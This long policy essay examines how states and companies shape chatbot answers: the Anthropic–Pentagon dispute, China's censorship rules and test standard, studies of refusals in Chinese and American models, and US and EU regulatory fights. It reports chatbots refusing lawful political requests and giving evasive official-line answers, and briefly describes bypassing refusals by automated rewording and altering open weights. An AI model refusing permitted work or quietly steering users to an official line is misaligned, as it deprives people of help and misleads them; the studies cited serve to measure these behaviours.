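Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons differ in substance. If the Pentagon approved a drone that picks its own targets, and its policy allowed this, Anthropic's limit would forbid the use of Claude in the drone, whereas OpenAI's would not apply, because no policy would require a human decision. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. This would help only if the policy in force then, in early 2026, was strict enough.

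On surveillance, OpenAI's revised terms come much closer to Anthropic's. They bar deliberate tracking of Americans with data bought from brokers, which current law may permit. But because the terms use the word "intentional", an agency could say it was watching foreigners and collected Americans' data by accident. Google's reported wording is weaker, and its contract reportedly gives the company no right to veto lawful operations.

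OpenAI's limits are weaker than Anthropic's but may be easier to enforce. OpenAI said it would run its models in its own cloud, keep its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI may be able to notice a breach, while Anthropic would have had to take the Pentagon's word that its limits were being followed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't test a filter on a classified network.

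### What did the dispute cost Anthropic?

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), which Anthropic put at about $14 billion in February 2026.

The designation and the boycott threatened far more. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if they took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. This forecast came from a party to the case, though the government offered no evidence against it. The losses up to then were smaller. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic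 to ask what the ban meant for them.

The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of that workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

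Anthropic grew elsewhere. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store within days of the ban, and the speed of the rise suggests that the dispute probably had a lot to do with it. The company said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, but that growth is much harder to attribute because sales to businesses were already rising fast. Some civilian agencies also kept buying Claude, including the Federal Communications Commission, which ordered it in May and July.

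Government lawyers cited the growth as proof that the label had done no harm. Lin gave it little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures in March. Her reasoning holds for the boycott, but the other designation stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic's sales still grew. The company seems to have been able to afford a narrow ban on Pentagon work. Nobody knows whether it could have afforded the full boycott, because that lasted only four weeks.

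### How much power did the customer have?

The Pentagon changed Anthropic's policy more than their public dispute suggests. It demanded the removal of every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them before the talks became public. Anthropic kept only the two limits it regarded as part of its reason for existing. The emails and sworn statements make this one of the better-documented cases of a customer loosening a company's rules.

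Its purchases, at 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, could not have settled those two on their own. Hegseth tried to add pressure by involving Anthropic's other customers. An ordinary client can cancel its own contract but can't order other clients to cancel theirs. The threat also reached companies outside the dispute. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

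Anthropic could hold out because it had many other customers and a model that parts of the government still wanted. A start-up that got 60% of its income from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse under the same deadline. If it had given in during private talks, the public might never have learned which limits it dropped.

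## How do states make chatbots follow an official line?

The Chinese government sets political limits for all chatbots offered to the public in mainland China and has companies test for them before release. A company can't refuse these limits and still offer its chatbot to the public there. In the US, by contrast, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling Claude to everybody else, and the neutrality order covers only what federal agencies buy.

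### China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The measures also ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service of a company that refuses to make corrections, and can block foreign services that break the rules.

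The Measures apply only to services for the public, so a university can build an unrestricted model for its own research. An earlier draft was harsher. According to The Decoder, the draft set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required a government safety review of every model.

In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this filing in 2024 and describes the process as government approval.

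### How a chatbot passes or fails

Companies can test a chatbot against these rules using the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it.

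The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, which include subversion and separatism but also pornography and violence
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as damage to their health or privacy
- two failures of accuracy and reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information

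Companies have to build their own test materials, including a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group. They also need at least 2,000 questions for testing the safety of answers, 500 questions the chatbot must refuse, and 500 it must not refuse. The questions it must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

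Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main set and 300 from each of the other two. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The main text sets the 90% minimum, while an appendix marked "for reference" gives the refusal rates and the sizes of the question sets.

Here are two invented models.

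| Test | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 990 |
| Refusals of 300 forbidden questions | At least 285 | 288 | 300 |
| Refusals of 300 permitted questions | At most 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Model B gives far fewer unsafe answers but fails because it refuses 8% of the permitted questions. Its developer could fix this by training it to give the official description when users ask about China's political system. The limit on refusals protects people from chatbots that are too cautious to be useful, but it also gives companies a reason to have their chatbots give approved answers instead of refusing.

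### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

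Switching the questions from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese developer to an American one, and the gap between the countries' models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. These results make it less likely that the models differ because they learned from different text or serve different customers. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and came out before the Measures took effect, which fits regulation as the cause. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove causation.

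The regulator gave more direct evidence in its public account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, where it credited companies such as 360 with getting better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in claiming success, but the account does show that it wanted these changes and was checking for them.

Newer models still treat China differently. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests that varied the place but not the task. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% in a foreign democracy and about 29% in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

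The Chinese models also refused requests for help with mobilising people more often (60%) than requests that only expressed a view (33%). They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even when the cause was pro-government. This resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

The chatbots are less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four could tell the two kinds of request apart, correctly labelling such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Their developers may have made them refuse a broad range of requests because the developers can be penalised for a forbidden answer.

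Chatbots can follow an official line without refusing to answer, so counting refusals misses part of the control. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were evasive, for example sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested different generations of Alibaba's Qwen on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers got the maximum score for following the Communist Party's account.

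That is consistent with companies responding to the limit on refusals. But 16 questions is a very small sample, and an AI judge did the scoring. The standard also grew out of a technical document from February 2024, so the timing doesn't settle whether the standard caused the change.

These models can also refuse requests based on true statements. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on factual claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was the only Chinese model tested whose compliance didn't drop sharply.

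### Data, training or filter?

A chatbot may give the official line because of the text it learned from, because post-training taught it to, or because a filter in the company's service removed a different answer. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the company's filters. Some also publish the base model, the version from before post-training. Asking the company's service, the unfiltered copy and the base model the same question helps to locate the cause.

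| Company's own service | Downloaded chatbot | Downloaded base model | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the question | Answers factually | Answers factually | Filter |
| Gives the official line | Gives the official line | Answers factually | Post-training |
| Gives the official line | Gives the official line | Gives the official line | Training data |

The comparison is less clear in practice because a base model continues text rather than answering questions, and the downloaded version may not match the one the service runs. Doubao and Qwen3.8 Max can't be downloaded at all, so Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of these models' filters from those of their training.

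The clearest evidence of a filter comes from Spörer's *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which asked models about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through the service of its developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Six of those questions concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. DeepSeek's service blocked five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such blocks were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts in the final data, but even a crude filter can disrupt ordinary work. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models search for information, Alibaba Cloud's filter completely blocked the Wikipedia articles on three former Chinese leaders.

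Filters explain only part of the restriction. When Quelle and colleagues tested Kimi K3, its compliance fell by 64 percentage points on claims critical of China. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts, which could account for at most 27.5 of those points, so most of the drop came from the model's own replies.

Post-training is the most likely source of much of the rest. GLM-Z1, a downloadable model from Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, including ones about Tiananmen, so it evidently had the information to answer them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activity of a Qwen base model with that of the finished chatbot. After adjustment on harmless text, the two matched on everything except topics sensitive in China. A pair of Llama models from Meta did not show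 this difference. This suggests that post-training introduced the sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether anyone did so on purpose.

DeepSeek's R1 model also has restrictions in its weights. A 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output. A filter in DeepSeek's service could not censor copies running elsewhere.

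State media can influence even American models through their training data. A study in Nature, described in Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (2026), found more than three million documents matching Chinese state media in a public training dataset. When the researchers trained a Llama model further on just 6,400 state-scripted news items, nearly 80% of its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. GPT-4o also described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English in 84% of comparisons. OpenAI need not have intended this, because a state that controls its press also shapes much of the text available in its language.

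### The same tools against ordinary harms

China's rules also cover dangers that worry parents and regulators elsewhere. The central government requires companies to prevent minors from becoming addicted to chatbots, and to warn or cut off people who use them for crimes such as fraud. Under the standard, a chatbot suitable for minors must let guardians limit its use, and one that offers psychological counselling needs extra protection. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for companion bots. They proposed showing users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. They would also prohibit content that endangers national security.

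A company can enforce all of this with the same layers of safeguards that American chatbots have. One classifier can look for both scams and calls to protest, and one list can contain both drug slang and the names of dissidents. Once the protective tools exist, adding political control takes little extra work. Combining the two also hides the political control, since a company could report that its chatbot refuses 96% of forbidden questions without revealing how many concern fraud and how many concern dissent. Publishing the questions and a separate score for each of the 31 risks would let people support the protection of children without having to accept the rest on trust.

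### India and Turkey

India's government reacted to a single answer from Google's Gemini. In February 2024 a user asked the chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. On 1 March the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Entrepreneurs protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

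Google restricted Gemini's answers about India's election that March. It had already planned such limits for elections around the world, so the minister's complaint can't fully explain the restriction.

India's rules on synthetic media, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video. The government also now gives platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A chatbot's written answer about Modi needs no label, but officials could order a platform to take down a post containing it. Three hours leaves little time to check whether such an order is lawful, although the short deadline helps people when fake nudes of them are spreading.

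Turkey used an older law, under which insulting the president can bring up to four years in prison. In July 2025, the same week that Grok praised Hitler, its replies to Turkish users insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and on 9 July an Ankara court restricted access to about 50 of Grok's posts. Grok itself stayed available. xAI fixed Grok for everyone that week, so the order's effect on the model can't be separated from the effect of that fix.

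China differs from India and Turkey mainly in that it acts before a chatbot is released and tells companies what to test. India tried a permission system but withdrew it within two weeks, and the Turkish court dealt with existing posts. Companies in India and Turkey have no official set of questions to train on, so they must guess which answers will anger the government. This may make them cautious about more subjects than the law covers. But they can also challenge the state in court with some hope of success, at least in India, where the Bombay High Court in September 2024 struck down a rule that let a government unit label online reports about the government's work as false. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all operate in India and Turkey, whereas China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

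Russia's results may be closer to China's. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared chatbots' answers about political figures and found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of those refusals may only mean that a model did not recognise the person.

### Market access, and limits that travel

Chinese developers must comply with the rules to serve their home market. Large companies also help write the tests. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Foreign companies can comply through a partner. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. The standard also covers models that run on a phone, and requires a keyword filter on the device that updates when the phone goes online.

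Restrictions in a model's weights remain when people copy the model, unlike filters that a company adds to its own service. A foreign business that builds a travel assistant on a Chinese model could unknowingly adopt these restrictions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

Open weights also make the limits easier to remove. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups altered DeepSeek R1 to answer political questions while largely keeping its other abilities. Refusals can also be bypassed without changing the model. Liu and colleagues used a program to search for other wordings of a separate set of authoritarian requests, and got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' English refusals. These methods help people who know that something is missing,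 but do little for a student who receives a smooth official answer and has no reason to look further.

American models also sometimes apply foreign speech limits. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from American companies and DeepSeek, as Osmonbekov reports. On average they refused 34% of requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so the pattern is avoidable. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi and wrote every one about Erdoğan, which suggests that Turkey's laws influenced that model less than China's.

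Some of this caution is defensible, since a user in Bangkok could go to prison for a flyer mocking Thailand's king. But the Board ran its tests from Australia, where the flyers were legal. A chatbot could better protect the user in Bangkok by explaining the legal risk and then letting them decide whether they still want the flyer.

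## How do companies and governments fight over the rules themselves?

In China, a chatbot company must accept the government's limits or give up the market, but in the United States and Europe it can also try to change the law. AI companies and their investors have lobbied, sued and paid for election advertising, and the Trump administration has attacked state and European rules while adding controls of its own. Opponents of such rules most often argue that they slow innovation and help a rival, usually China, take the lead.

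### Do safety rules hand the lead to China?

This argument works only if leading in AI brings large benefits, safety rules noticeably slow American companies, and Chinese companies don't carry a similar burden. On the first point, the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recalls that within hours of taking office, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government. Trump thought it threatened to slow innovation and cede the lead to China.

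There is some evidence that rules are costly, especially for small companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the quality controls that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 if it started from scratch. €300,000 is 15% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million, but 0.003% for a company that earns €10 billion. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. That law covered far more than AI, so the result applies only loosely to chatbots.

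The comparison with China is weaker. Chinese chatbot companies have to test for 31 kinds of risk and file their algorithms before launch, yet American officials still worry about them as rivals. Heavy rules about what a public chatbot may say evidently don't stop a country from building strong models. A rule that delays training or releasing a new model could matter more in a race, and the administration has imposed such delays itself. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the government's limits on new American models could slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory.

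Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules protect careful companies from careless ones. A company that pays for good filters may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage, as the penalty did in the game between two companies. Clear rules also make planning easier. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which officials intervened case by case, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. But a rule protects careful companies only if somebody enforces it, and a large company may welcome an expensive rule because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

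### The order against state AI laws

Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A second attempt at pre-emption failed that autumn, and a draft presidential order against state laws leaked on 20 November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

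A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered "onerous", and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.

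The order gives state child-safety laws only limited protection. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave lawful state rules on child safety alone, but that exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. The Commerce Department also had to look for laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. California's SB 243 makes chatbot operators publish their procedures for suicidal users, so a company could at least try to argue that it does this.

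The first big target was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which mainly covered automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. SpaceX's AI unit sued in April 2026 under its old name, xAI, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Assistant attorney general Harmeet Dhillon said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order contained a more careful version of this objection, that a model might have to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

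Colorado repealed the law before a court could rule on it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that enforcement is suspended. The federal challenge probably added to the pressure to repeal the original law, but legislators had already postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still used the repealed law as its example.

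### A state ban on undressing people with AI

Since 1 August 2026, a Minnesota law has barred companies from letting users make nudified images of people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. SpaceX's AI unit sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The company objects that it could be liable even if it had banned such images and tried to stop them (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

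This is a serious objection, because no filter is perfect. If a company's filter let through one forbidden image in every million edits, and Minnesotans made ten million edits a year, the company could owe $5 million. It might switch off image editing in the state, even for people who use it to try on clothes. But a law that excused any company with a written ban would have excused xAI in January.

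The Justice Department took no side on whether to suspend Minnesota's ban on image "nudification", but told the court that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing, and found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question remains open.

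### Did Washington stop the states?

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for publishing its list. The list was still unpublished when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared, after the Justice Department intervened on 24 April. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. Mills notes that in October Connecticut began requiring employers who announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part.

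Congress tried again on 4 June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The freeze was aimed at laws on how companies develop models, so laws on how chatbots treat children might have survived.

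By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. The administration has helped remove one, and its lawsuits may discourage others, but it hasn't achieved general pre-emption. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

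### Election money

AI companies' leaders and investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Much of their political money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and OpenAI investors funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

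*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the groups' filings with the Federal Election Commission. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on supporting and opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written a New York AI safety bill that dealt with severe risks rather than everyday chatbot answers. He lost in June. His defeat alone can't show that the money decided the race, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

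The industry was much less active in the autumn. Only 5% of the groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

AI super PACs didn't campaign for only one party. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) studied more than 300 video campaigns and found one praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Supporting both parties makes sense for donors who want allies in office whichever party wins.

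Official filings don't show all the money involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors, including money for non-profits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

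### Government access to new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created the administration's own system for checking new models. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported.

Under this order, the government uses a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack computer systems. If the director of the National Security Agency finds the model capable enough, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*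 (2026) pointed out that this leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the control on Fable, the public version, as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, perhaps because a chatbot company can't easily check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

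On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the government approved a wide release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, argues that this system was licensing in practice. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources, and the centre often criticises Trump. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that shares many of the administration's aims, also called the system "de facto involuntary" licensing. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government remove a competitor's products, and it waited for approval.

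The government's motives are disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the action against Anthropic continued the Pentagon feud. That is possible, but officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no such feud, and let Anthropic's models return after 19 days. Even Conner accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, given how well the model could hack.

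A company can't know whether officials are treating it like its competitors if the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. They agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

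*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns models breaking into computers and has little to do with which images Grok will generate. The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

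| US measure | Everyday content or severe risks? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Both, since it targets state AI laws in general | Binds federal agencies, not states |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Everyday content | Binding and in force |
| House draft of June 2026 | Mostly severe risks | Not passed |
| June 2026 order | Severe risks, chiefly hacking | Voluntary |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Severe risks | Binding until lifted |
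| White House accord | Severe risks | Voluntary |

A measure against severe risks can affect ordinary users. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, people who used it for homework lost access, as did any hackers. Conner also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a chatbot's political answers before they approve its release. He offers no example, but such demands would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

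### Europe delays its AI Act

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The EU adopted it in 2026 as part of a package to simplify its digital laws.

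The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026 but now apply from December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies had also wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, but those duties took effect on time in August 2025.

Lobbying probably contributed to the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, calculated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. But the Commission also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards were late and companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly how.

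The package did little to loosen the rules for everyday content, because the high-risk rules mostly concern decisions about jobs, credit and schooling. Companies with image generators already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. The package also added one limit, a ban on nudification tools, which lawmakers introduced after the Grok scandal despite pressure to deregulate.

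### Did American pressure slow European enforcement?

The Trump administration regards Europe's platform rules as censorship of Americans and an unfair burden on American companies. Its concern about speech is reasonable in principle, because a platform may find it easier to apply one strict rule worldwide than to treat each country differently. But the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking public data, not for leaving up lawful posts.

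| Date | Pressure from the US | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | Opened its case against X |
| July 2024 | | Found provisionally that X had broken the rules |
| July 2025 | Trade talks, with tariffs at stake | Reportedly delayed its decision on X |
| 4–5 December 2025 | Vice President JD Vance attacked the expected fine | Fined X €120 million |
| 16 December 2025 | The US trade office threatened European firms such as SAP and Spotify | |
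| 23 December 2025 | The State Department barred five Europeans from the US | |
| 26 January 2026 | | Opened the Grok investigation |
| July 2026 | Continued US opposition to the fine | Approved X's action plan |

The visa bans targeted Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One was Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published the estimate of 3 million sexualised Grok images a month later. So the threat didn't silence him, though it may have made others more cautious.

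There is good evidence of some delay. The Commission took seven months to reach its provisional findings on X, then almost 17 more to impose the fine. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing officials, that the Commission was holding back its decision during the trade talks. A competition case is a clearer example. In September 2025 the Commission's trade chief reportedly held up a fine on Google because of tariff negotiations. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

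The Commission fined X the day after Vance's attack and opened the Grok case a month after the visa bans. If the threats were meant to stop enforcement, they failed both times. They may have reduced the fine, though. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission hasn't published a calculation that would show whether politics affected the amount.

The Commission's Grok investigation had produced no decision after ten months, which is weak evidence of American influence. The earlier X case took two years, but nearly half of that was after Trump returned to office, so it isn't a reliable measure of the Commission's normal speed. Ofcom, which answers to a different government and applies a different law, had also not decided its own Grok case by then. Slow procedures could explain both delays, though American pressure on Britain could also have affected Ofcom. The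 Commission's internal drafts and calendars would be better evidence than the dates alone.
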